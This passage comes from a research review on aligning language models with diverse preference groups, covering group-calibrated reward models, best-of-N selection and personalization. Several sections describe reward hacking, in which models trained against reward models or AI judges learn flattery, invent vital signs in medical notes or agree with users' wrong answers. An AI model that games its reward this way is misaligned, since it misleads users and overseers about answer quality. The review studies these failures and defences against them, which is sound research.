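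These results are much better than the theory guarantees. The simulated choices always followed the ratings, apart from random tie-breaking, so β and the guaranteed distortion are both infinite. With noisier simulated choices (β = 4), GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09 on coffee and 1.06 on the sky question, against 1.27 and 1.32 for Nash learning. Even then, the theorem guarantees little with only about 3,000 comparisons, because it allows a margin of about 0.85 out of a maximum of 1 for the population as a whole.

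The researchers looked at part of the data, then chose the coffee groups by judgment, deliberately including groups with unusual tastes. Groups that a developer picks without looking at the data might gain less.

A chatbot is also a much harder case than the four-coffee example, because the theorem covers one prompt and a fixed list of answers, while a language model faces endless prompts, each with endless possible answers. The developer must specify the groups in advance and know which ones every user belongs to, both in training and in use. Custom instructions and stored memories might supply some of that information, but collecting it creates the same privacy problems as asking raters who they are.

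GLHF also learns directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, so its success is not evidence that a multicalibrated reward model would lead to an equally good policy.

### Where overestimates collect

Liu and colleagues warn that training against a reward model favours answers that the model overrates, however well calibrated it is on the answers that raters judged. They say the resulting answers are typically repetitive, overly wordy or stylistically exaggerated.

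In best-of-*N* sampling, the user sees the highest-scoring of *N* answers. Suppose that 98% of answers are ordinary, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model ranks them correctly for groups A and B. The other 2% flatter the user, and the model scores them above all the ordinary ones. Group A values the flattering answers at 1, while group B values them at 0.

| Answers generated | Chance that the user sees flattery | Average value for A | Average value for B |
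|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 73% | 1.00 | 0.27 |

Group B gains at first, because choosing among a few answers usually yields a good ordinary one. With 64 answers to choose from, the group is worse off than with no selection.

An audit could easily miss this. If raters compare random pairs, only 3.9% contain one flattering answer and one ordinary one. Suppose the model predicts that the flattering answer will win 90% of these comparisons, but group B chooses it in only 10%. The mistake adds at most 0.031 to group B's calibration error, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. Adding "group B on flattering answers" to the list of groups would reveal the mistake, but the developer would have to suspect beforehand that flattery was a problem.

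Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general formula. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true value of answers whose score is higher than a fraction *u* of all scores. The average value of the selected answer is then

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

As *N* grows, the weight *N u*ᴺ⁻¹ shifts towards the highest scores. When the highest-scoring of 64 answers is selected, it comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that generating more answers can do harm only if true value falls as the score rises over some range of scores. A developer can apply this to each group by checking whether the highest-scoring answers are the ones that group values most. Calibration error is barely affected by the top of the score range, because so few comparisons fall there.

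### How often training exploits the scores

Experiments usually show the pattern in group B's column. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2023 study that used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained an AI to score well on a smaller one. The larger model's scores for the AI rose at first, then fell as training continued.

Recalibrating the scores on typical answers may not prevent this. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write notes on medical consultations. An AI judge scored the notes for completeness and overrated those with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. They revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained the model against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more invented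 vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight were typical notes, but fell to 1.0% when they came from a method called envelope sampling.

Envelope sampling selects more of the answers that could become common if a model were trained against the current scores. In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model originally agreed with the mistake 3.1% of the time. Training still raised that rate above 33% after 256 labels on typical answers, but lowered it to 2.1% with 256 labels from envelope sampling. Both tests were controlled demonstrations. The medical test used another language model in place of doctors, and the trivia test allowed only two answers per question.

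Gui and colleagues found that such failures were uncommon in tasks with checkable answers. With up to 32 answers per prompt, the top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, and all six involved writing code. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as their own measure. Reward models that rank answers accurately may therefore be fairly safe at moderate *N*, at least where everyone agrees on what counts as correct.

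None of these experiments separates raters by group, so the idea that groups with fewer comparisons suffer more is an inference, though a reasonable one. A group with 400 comparisons has judged 800 answers, and only about eight of them are in the top 1% of scores, compared with about 400 for a group with 20,000 comparisons. The reward model therefore has much less chance to learn which high-scoring answers the smaller group dislikes.

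Policy training can also disadvantage a minority group even when the reward model scores answers correctly for that group. Some methods judge each answer by comparing its score with those of other answers in the same batch. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that minority signals can get lost this way, and proposes comparing an answer only with others scored for the same preference group.

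General defences against exploitation may not help small groups much. Combining several reward models reduces exploitation, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that all the models can share the same failure, and models trained on one pool are likely to share its gaps. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic selection rule for best-of-*N*. A rule that marks down unfamiliar answers could also mark down the ones a minority wants, if the training data contained few such answers. It might be better to spend a limited budget on asking members of small groups to judge the answers that envelope sampling selects.

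### Should different groups get different answers?

The basic argument for giving users different answers is that one answer can't satisfy people who want opposite things. Brodkey and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of user and two answers, where each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike gives an average of 0.5, while one that can tell the types apart can give everyone 1.

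Gârbacea argues that training on pooled preferences serves a hypothetical average user and lets down people whose preferences are unusual in several respects at once. Her argument concerns individuals rather than groups. She says that adapting to these people need not make anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and prediction tasks. She responds to the objection that most people already seem satisfied by arguing that users have never seen the alternative, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority.

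Demographic groups may be a poor basis for adapting a model's answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict and 152 value profiles from a nationally representative survey. Selecting the values relevant to each question, then adapting the answer to them, worked better than giving the model either the user's demographics or their whole value profile. But the gains varied with which values a user put first, so adapting answers can itself create differences in how well people are served.

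Shirali and colleagues would still keep one policy where truth or safety is at stake. Gârbacea takes several further objections to personalization seriously. If every user gets a different system, regulators will find the systems harder to audit, and people will lose the shared facts they need for public debate. A system that models a user's values and weaknesses can manipulate that user. It can also confirm users' opinions so consistently that they never reconsider them, a concern she traces to Eli Pariser's 2011 work on filter bubbles. And it can infer political views or health conditions from preferences that look harmless.

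She answers that a single policy also shapes opinions, by making them more alike. In one study she cites, extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. She proposes limiting what may vary between users. Tone, length, format and technical level can adapt to the user. Adapting on value-laden topics needs safeguards, including letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties should be the same for everyone.

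This division also addresses a weakness in GLHF, which measures benefit by ratings alone. If a group preferred a false explanation of why the sky is blue, GLHF would learn to give them that explanation. Removing false answers from the list before training would solve this, because the guarantee would then compare the policy only with true answers.

Serving every group is hard when a preference also affects safety, as the choice between a cautious and a direct answer often does. If the question is about films, a caveat is a matter of taste, and groups A and B can each get the answer they prefer. If it is about combining two medicines, the caveat may protect the user, so the AI should still include it for group B, which dislikes caveats, but word it briefly.
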